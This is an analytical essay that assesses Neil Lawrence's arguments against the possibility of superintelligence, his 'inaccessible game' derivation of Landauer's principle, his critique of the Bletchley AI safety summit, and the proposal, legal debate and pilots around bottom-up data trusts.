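Q ≥ k<sub>B</sub>T log 2

Here T is the temperature and k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so even a demon must use energy to make decisions.

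In a footnote, Lawrence narrowed his target to a "superintelligence singularity". This makes the comparison much more reasonable, because endless self-improvement would need unlimited resources. But a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without breaking the second law.

He dropped that caution in March 2026, at a Cambridge meeting in memory of the physicist David MacKay. In the slides for his talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence "violates fundamental physical law", because nothing can learn infinitely fast, have infinite memory, compute without energy or be perfectly efficient. Those limits are real, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require breaking any of them.

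Lawrence's own numbers leave a lot of room for machines to be more efficient than the brain. He calculated that a brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need at least 100 joules a year under Landauer's principle, while a real brain uses about 600 million, or six million times the minimum. Even with the higher estimate of the brain's computing power that he used in the book, it uses about 6,000 times the minimum. A machine could also use more power than a brain, and a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much as 50 million brains.

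The limit on learning, which is the smallest error anyone can expect from a given amount of data, is no more of an obstacle, because it shrinks as the data grows.

### What the inaccessible game derives

The mathematics behind these talks comes from *The Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2025). The paper describes an abstract game with no players, in which uncertain quantities evolve according to rules about information. Entropy here measures uncertainty; a fair coin toss, for example, has one bit of entropy.

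Three of his four axioms come from earlier work by John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster, who used them to prove that the information lost in a process is a difference in entropy. Lawrence's fourth axiom seals the game off from outside observers. He takes this to mean that the entropies of the individual quantities always add up to the same total, C. It follows that

I + H = C

where H is the entropy of the whole system and I measures how strongly its parts are correlated. Take two coins that always land the same way up. Each has one bit of entropy, so C is 2. But anyone who sees one coin also knows the other, so H is 1 and I is 1. Lawrence then assumes that H rises as fast as the rules allow. The coins gradually become independent, until H is 2 and I is 0.

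From this he derived behaviour that resembles real physics. The system's motion splits into a part that raises entropy, like friction, and a part that leaves entropy unchanged, like the motion of a frictionless pendulum. Physicists use a framework called GENERIC for systems that combine the two. In very large systems, under certain conditions, Lawrence's fixed total also behaves like conserved energy.

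He then derived Landauer's principle. Erasing a bit lowers the entropy of one quantity, so the entropy of the others must rise to compensate. Just moving the information elsewhere would not erase it, so the entropy of the whole system has to rise. Converting that increase into energy gives Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit.

Rolf Landauer published his principle in 1961, so the paper reaches a known limit in a new way. It contains no argument about superintelligence. To make one, Lawrence would have to work out how much intelligence a given amount of energy can make possible. He acknowledged in the blog post that the work was "clearly still a long way from its destination" and probably contained clumsy mistakes.

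Lawrence has also since changed the game's foundations, replacing Shannon entropy with its quantum version, von Neumann entropy. According to *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026), the game should start with H at zero. Shannon entropy doesn't allow this, because if each coin is uncertain, the pair can't be certain. Quantum theory does, because two entangled particles can be in a definite joint state while each one alone is uncertain.

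*The No Barber Principle* (Lawrence, 2026) gives a second reason for the switch. A self-contained game should never need an outside referee to settle its rules. It would need one if the rules led to a paradox like that of the barber who shaves all those, and only those, who don't shave themselves. Such paradoxes arise when a rule applies to itself, which requires a copy of the rule as its own input. Quantum theory, unlike classical probability, does not allow free copying. This removes the form of information loss that originally motivated the game. Lawrence describes the arguments as "informal, but suggestive".

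Lawrence's confidence has varied. In January 2026, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, he considered Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that predicts the whole future from the laws of nature, complete data and enough computation. He asked whether proving that any of these is irreducible would make demon-like intelligence impossible, and answered "I don't know". Even such a proof would rule out only something close to omniscience. Two months later, he made the flat statement about physical law.

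By June, in his slides for *The Inaccessible Game*, a talk in Rome, Lawrence had put a question mark after Landauer's principle as the solution to Maxwell's demon. In October, in *Information and Intelligence*, a talk at Pembroke College, Lawrence (2026) asked whether perpetual motion and the singularity share the "same fundamental impossibility" but left out the March slides that answered yes. He also said that if his conservation rule is flawed, "everything else I've done collapses". He has not retracted the March claim, but his mathematics can support only the October version.

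### Can AI improve itself?

In the March slides, Lawrence also called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at making itself better, a fallacy. Every round of improvement takes learning, memory and computation, and he argued that the limits on these prevent runaway growth. Such limits do rule out endless growth, but their existence doesn't show where growth would stop, and his own energy figures would allow it to continue well beyond the level of the human brain.

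AI companies already use their models to write code for later ones, so part of the process is under way. Finding new ideas may be harder to automate, and Lawrence gave a better reason for doubt here in his 2016 review. He wrote that AI research explores unknown territory and that nobody can reach a discovery just by assigning resources to it. He compared it to the voyage of Columbus, who set out for Asia and died without realising that he had found somewhere else. This argument gives us reason to distrust confident dates for a singularity, but not to think one is impossible.

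### Boogeyman diplomacy

Lawrence also complains that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from existing problems. In the 2016 review he wrote that machines could use personal data to second-guess people without any higher intelligence. When Phelan asked him about machines escaping human control, he replied, "To the extent that it could happen, it has already happened." He meant that digital systems have stopped people in banking, law and accounting from using their own judgement on individual cases.

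He applied this to diplomacy in October 2023, just before the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of the most advanced AI models. His post *Boogeyman Diplomacy* describes his young son heading towards a pile of glass, nails and lead-painted boards behind the family's garage. Lawrence's father-in-law called out that a boogeyman was there. Lawrence also wanted the boy to stay away, but would have preferred him to understand the real dangers.

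Lawrence thinks AI poses two real problems: a few companies control access to information, and automated systems make decisions about people. He thought the summit had merged them into one imaginary threat. If a garage has rats and asbestos, he wrote, the owner should deal with each separately and not worry about an asbestos-breathing rat. Competition authorities were already working on the first problem, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, addressed the second.

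However, some dangers fit neither category. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, delegates discussed how terrorists and other non-state groups might misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons. Breaking up a monopoly or regulating automated decisions would not prevent such misuse.

Lawrence warned that the summit could distract people from present harms, and hoped that it might get the US and China talking again.

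The evidence on distraction is mixed. Delegates did discuss bias, job losses and the concentration of economic power, and they regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled". But most of the civil society groups in London for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead. CSIS also reported that Vice President Kamala Harris described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

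The summit's main legacy in Britain is what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its research includes the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are real dangers.

But the institute does little about the problems Lawrence listed. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The summit clearly directed public money towards the risks of frontier models, but it is much harder to tell whether work on competition or automated decisions suffered as a result.

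Later events have given more support to Lawrence's hope for diplomacy. He argued that the US and Chinese governments would find it far easier to agree about imagined risks than about the real problems of their different societies. Both countries sent delegates to the Bletchley summit, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

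The two governments therefore found some common ground on keeping machines under control, as Lawrence had hoped, though nobody can say how much Bletchley contributed. But their agreement concerned nuclear weapons, which are a real danger and not just a boogeyman.

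## Data trusts: the proposal and what became of it

Lawrence disliked talk of superintelligence partly because he thought a different danger already existed. In *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy* (2015), he wrote that he worried less about machines than about "the humans with enhanced powers of data access". In response, he proposed the data trust, a legal trust in which people pool their rights over personal data under a trustee who must act for them.

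Lawrence (2016) explained in *Data Trusts* that the idea came out of conversations with the barrister Jonathan Price in early 2015. People give away data a little at a time, to organisations far larger than they are. Data protection law gives them rights, but Lawrence argued that it is powerless when no individual can hold such a large company to account. A British regulator can do little about data stored abroad, and the EU had taken about twenty years to replace its previous data protection law.

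His main example was the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that had shared up to 1.6 million patients' records with DeepMind. Writing in the Guardian's *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (2016), Lawrence accepted that combining records could improve medicine. He objected that the hospital relied on implied consent, so it did not even have to tell patients about the deal. Nobody involved was acting for the patients alone, since doctors had research careers to think about and DeepMind was a business. (The UK's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospital had broken the law.)

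Lawrence modelled data trusts on Victorian land societies. After 1832 a man could get the vote by owning freehold land, but most could not afford to buy it alone. The societies bought large plots and divided them among their members, who then qualified to vote.

### Could data rules steer AI?

Lawrence went further in his 2016 review of Bostrom's book, writing that AI breakthroughs depended on the accumulation of personal data, so reforming the rules on data was an opportunity to control how AI developed.

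That was a reasonable view of the systems that choose adverts and news feeds, which can't work without records of what people do. It fits language models much less well, because companies train them on huge amounts of public text and, increasingly, on text generated by other models or problems whose answers a computer can check. If a trust withdrew everything its million members had ever posted, the next model would probably be about as capable. Deleting a document from a company's files also doesn't change a model already trained on it, and generated mathematics problems aren't personal data.

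Data rules have more influence over how people use the models. A trustee could set conditions for an AI assistant's access to someone's email or medical records, or for researchers' access to scarce data such as hospital scans. Lawrence's claim therefore holds for particular uses of AI, but data trusts would give the public little control over how powerful the models become.

### The 2019 proposal

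Lawrence developed the idea with Sylvie Delacroix, then a law professor at the University of Birmingham. Their 2019 paper, *Bottom-up data Trusts*, starts from a harm that builds up slowly. Any single fact about a person may be trivial, but thousands together show what motivates them. Companies use this knowledge to make many small decisions about what the person sees or is offered. Each decision is too minor to challenge in court, but together they can change the person's life.

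One popular remedy is to let people own their data. Delacroix and Lawrence thought data was more like a river than a house, because everyone along the bank has some rights and what one person does affects those downstream. They also doubted that ownership would help much, because few people have the time or knowledge to manage their data. Money can't easily repair the harm either.

Individual consent has a similar weakness. People can usually only accept or refuse, and they rarely understand the terms. The GDPR gives them stronger rights, but few people use those rights. The paper cites a study in which some large organisations reported that no one had ever asked to see the data held about them, more than fifteen years after people gained the right to ask.

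Delacroix and Lawrence proposed that people hand these neglected rights to a trustee. Three of them matter most:

| GDPR right | What it gives the trustee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Knowledge of what a company holds | The company can take a month and choose the format |
| Portability | A way to send data to organisations that accept the trust's terms | It covers only data the person provided, and only where the company relies on consent or a contract |
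| Erasure | A way to withdraw data from organisations that don't | Companies and researchers can refuse on several grounds |

The trustee's main job is to negotiate for all the members at once, under terms they accepted when they joined. Some trusts might consult their members constantly, like a cooperative, while others would leave more to the trustee. The trustee doesn't need to store the data. It could stay with the companies that hold it, or one trust could set the policy and pay another to run the servers.

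The trustee would owe members a fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A trustee can receive a fee but can't let its own interests conflict with the members' interests. If a member complains to a court, the trustee has to show that it acted properly.

Delacroix and Lawrence rejected a rival plan from Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor who wanted technology companies themselves to accept fiduciary duties. They argued that a company that makes money from people's data can't be wholly loyal to both those people and its shareholders. They compared such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

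They also wanted many trusts, because people disagree about how their data should be used. One trust might open its data to medical research, another might try to earn money for its members, and a third might share as little as possible. Members could switch trusts when their views changed, and a trust that served them badly would lose them.

A data trust gets its bargaining power from its size, so the more trusts there are, the weaker each one may be. Trusts with similar terms could bargain together, but a member who cares mainly about privacy and one who wants to be paid will not always want the same deal.

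### A shopper joins a trust

Supermarket loyalty cards are one of the paper's five case studies. Researchers who study diet usually ask people what they eat, and people tend to shift their answers towards what they think is normal. Card records would show what they actually bought. But shoppers signed up to a discount scheme whose terms probably did not mention medical research, so scientists rarely get to use the records.

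Suppose a shopper with cards from two supermarkets joins a trust that supports health research. Joining is the only decision she makes. A university asks the trust for data to study diabetes. The trustee checks the study against the trust's terms and negotiates safeguards for everyone, such as letting only health professionals see the records. The trustee then uses the members' portability rights to make both supermarkets send their data to the university. If the university breaks the agreement, the trustee can demand that it erase the data and can turn down its next request.

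Leaving is harder, partly because the GDPR lets researchers refuse to erase data if losing it would seriously damage their study. She could stop future sharing but might not be able to make the university erase what it already has. Her card may also record food bought for a whole household. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledged that it can be nearly impossible to separate one person's data from everyone else's, and left each trust to write its own rules for departing members.

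### Other things called data trusts

By the time the paper came out, the British government was using the same name for something different. Its 2017 review of the AI industry, by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, recommended data trusts to help organisations share data with companies developing AI. Hall and Pesenti described data trusts as "a set of relationships underpinned by a repeatable framework" and said they were not legal entities, as Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) note in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*.

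The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, then ran three government-funded pilots that ended in March 2019. One examined whether a trust could help conservationists share recordings and images to fight the illegal wildlife trade, and another looked at food waste. The third, in Greenwich, considered data on parking, electric car charging and the heating of social housing.

The institute wanted independent trustees with binding responsibilities, so its version was stricter than the review's. But in these pilots the data would come mostly from organisations, and the aim was to increase data sharing. Lawrence wanted to give individuals more power over companies, including the power to refuse. Jeni Tennison, the institute's chief executive, acknowledged the difference by listing "people-led data trusts" among the alternatives that needed more research.

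The pilots were feasibility studies. When they finished, WILDLABS, the institute's partner on the wildlife project, was still looking for money to set up a trust.

### Can a trustee hold data rights?

The Open Data Institute also commissioned a legal report from Queen Mary University of London and two law firms. It concluded that trust law was not suitable for data trusts. Its most basic objection was that data is not property in the sense that trust law requires, so nobody can put it in a trust.

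Delacroix and Lawrence replied that a trust holds rights, even if nobody owns the thing those rights concern. When a solicitor keeps a client's money in a bank account, for example, the trust holds a right to payment from the bank, not physical cash. Lau and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, reached the same conclusion. They accepted that information is not property, but argued that a right of access to a digital file can be held in trust if it has economic value. A trust lawyer writing for Oxford Law Blogs also rejected the report's claim.

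The legal report raised two further objections. One was that a trust has to benefit its own beneficiaries, which could stop it sharing data for the public good. Lau and colleagues answered that a charitable trust can serve the public and that the law counts useful research as education. They compared such a trust to a library that admits researchers on certain conditions. The other objection was that companies would stay away because trustees may not profit from their position. But the rule forbids only unauthorised profits, and a trustee can be paid and can even be one of several beneficiaries. Lawrence would not want a data company as trustee in any case.

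These replies show that some data trusts are legally possible, but not whether Lawrence's version is. The Singapore paper's main example involves commercial rights, with a phone company and a transport company giving a trustee contractual access to their databases. The paper also explains that some rights are too personal to put in a trust, such as the right to vote or to choose whom to marry. An individual's right to see or delete her own data comes from human rights law, so a court might treat it as too personal as well. Delacroix and Lawrence saw no obvious public policy reason to do so.

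Delegation is the more serious problem. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints for them, but it doesn't mention the rights to access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence conceded that people could not yet assign those three rights to a trustee and that lawmakers would have to legislate to allow it. They thought a national government could do this without breaching EU law, since companies' obligations would not increase. They also pointed out that using a contract or a company instead of a trust to exercise members' rights would raise the same difficulty.

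A trustee can act as people's agent without holding their data rights. In the UK, a solicitor or anyone else with written authority can already make an access request for another person. A trustee could do this for a million people, but each of them could withdraw their authority at any time, so the trustee would be in a weaker position than if it held the rights.

### The law since 2019

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates "data intermediation services", businesses that connect people or companies that have data with those who want to use it. These businesses must register with a national authority, keep this work in a separate legal entity, and not use the data for their own purposes. A service that helps individuals exercise their rights must also act in their best interests, which the preamble calls a fiduciary duty and which is very close to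 what Delacroix and Lawrence asked for.

But the Act doesn't solve the delegation problem. The European Commission's first draft stated that people could not delegate their GDPR rights to a data cooperative. The final version dropped that sentence and states only that the rights are personal and that people can't waive them. This doesn't rule out an agent exercising the rights, but it gives a trustee little legal support. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the registration scheme voluntary.

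The UK had left the EU by then and has taken a narrower route. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes, modelled on the rules that allow a budgeting app to see a customer's bank account. Companies in an industry with such a scheme must send a customer's data to a third party the customer has authorised. Ministers can also let that third party act for the customer, for example by switching supplier. A data trust could apply for this role, and in those industries it would have much of what the 2019 paper called for. In other industries it would still depend on individual authorisations.

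### Joining, paying and sharing with relatives

Even with perfect laws, people might not join. Delacroix and Lawrence worried that trusts would attract only those who already understood the risks and needed help least. They suggested that the state could enrol everyone in a publicly funded default trust, much as employers enrol workers in pensions, and remind them often that they could leave. They also recognised that a person who never chose a trust has not really consented to what its trustee does. Lawrence had made the same complaint about the Royal Free.

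Delacroix and Lawrence raised questions about funding in the paper but answered few of them. A trustee needs insurance to compensate members if their data is lost, and somebody has to pay for it. Charging members would put off the poorest, while taking a share of data sales would encourage the trustee to sell more. They asked whether the public should fund trustees as it funds doctors. Public funding would remove the temptation to sell, but a trust that depends on government money may be reluctant to confront the government over its use of data.

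A trust may also struggle to bargain with large platforms. It can threaten to withdraw its members from a social network, but they may lose touch with friends if they leave. According to the paper, a trust's bargaining power should grow as more people join. Until then, a platform could refuse to negotiate, and few people will join a trust that can't win anything for them.

Some data also concerns several people at once. A woman who shares her genome reveals things about her siblings and children, who may have joined trusts with opposite policies. Delacroix and Lawrence suggested a family trust, in which someone places genetic data under a trustee for the benefit of relatives. This would work for a family that agrees, but they didn't claim to have solved the problem for families that disagree, and offered trusts as a place to debate it.

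### What was tried

In October 2020 Lawrence and Delacroix launched the Data Trusts Initiative at Cambridge, which they co-chaired, to test the idea in practice. A donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for it, but the University of Cambridge's *New Data Trusts Initiative will spearhead community-focused data governance* does not give the amount. According to Lawrence (2022) in *AI and Data Trusts*, the initiative brought together more than 200 researchers and practitioners in its first 18 months and funded seven research projects. One of the seven was a study of whether the GDPR allows people to delegate their rights to a trust (Data Trusts Initiative, 2021), so the founders were still working on the main legal question two years after their paper.

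According to ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative*, Lawrence's Cambridge group also advised the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that governments set up, on a project to promote data trusts. The partnership's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) contains a global survey and a legal review. The Open Data Institute worked on the survey with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, so the two British camps were now cooperating. A later report considered trusts for climate data.

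The Cambridge initiative announced two pilots in March 2022 (Gardner, 2022), though Lawrence counted three in a talk that May. In Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, two architects wanted residents to decide together how to use local data on matters such as health, the environment and planning. The other pilot, Born in Scotland, was attached to a study of pregnant women and their children. Its leaders wanted to give the participants, including young people, a say in how researchers used their health and social records.

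It is unclear whether either pilot became a working trust. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) described its pilot as a year-long project to establish one, and the team was still writing about its plans on the initiative's blog that October. The University of Cambridge's data trusts news page lists nothing after the launch of the pilots. This doesn't prove that they failed, since projects often continue after the publicity stops. But a working trust with real members would have helped promote the idea, so its supporters had good reason to announce one.

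The pilots would in any case have tested only the easier part of the proposal, because a town planning its own future and a medical study that wants volunteers both have good reason to cooperate with a trust. Lawrence's original complaint was about companies that have no such reason, and neither pilot set out to bargain with one.
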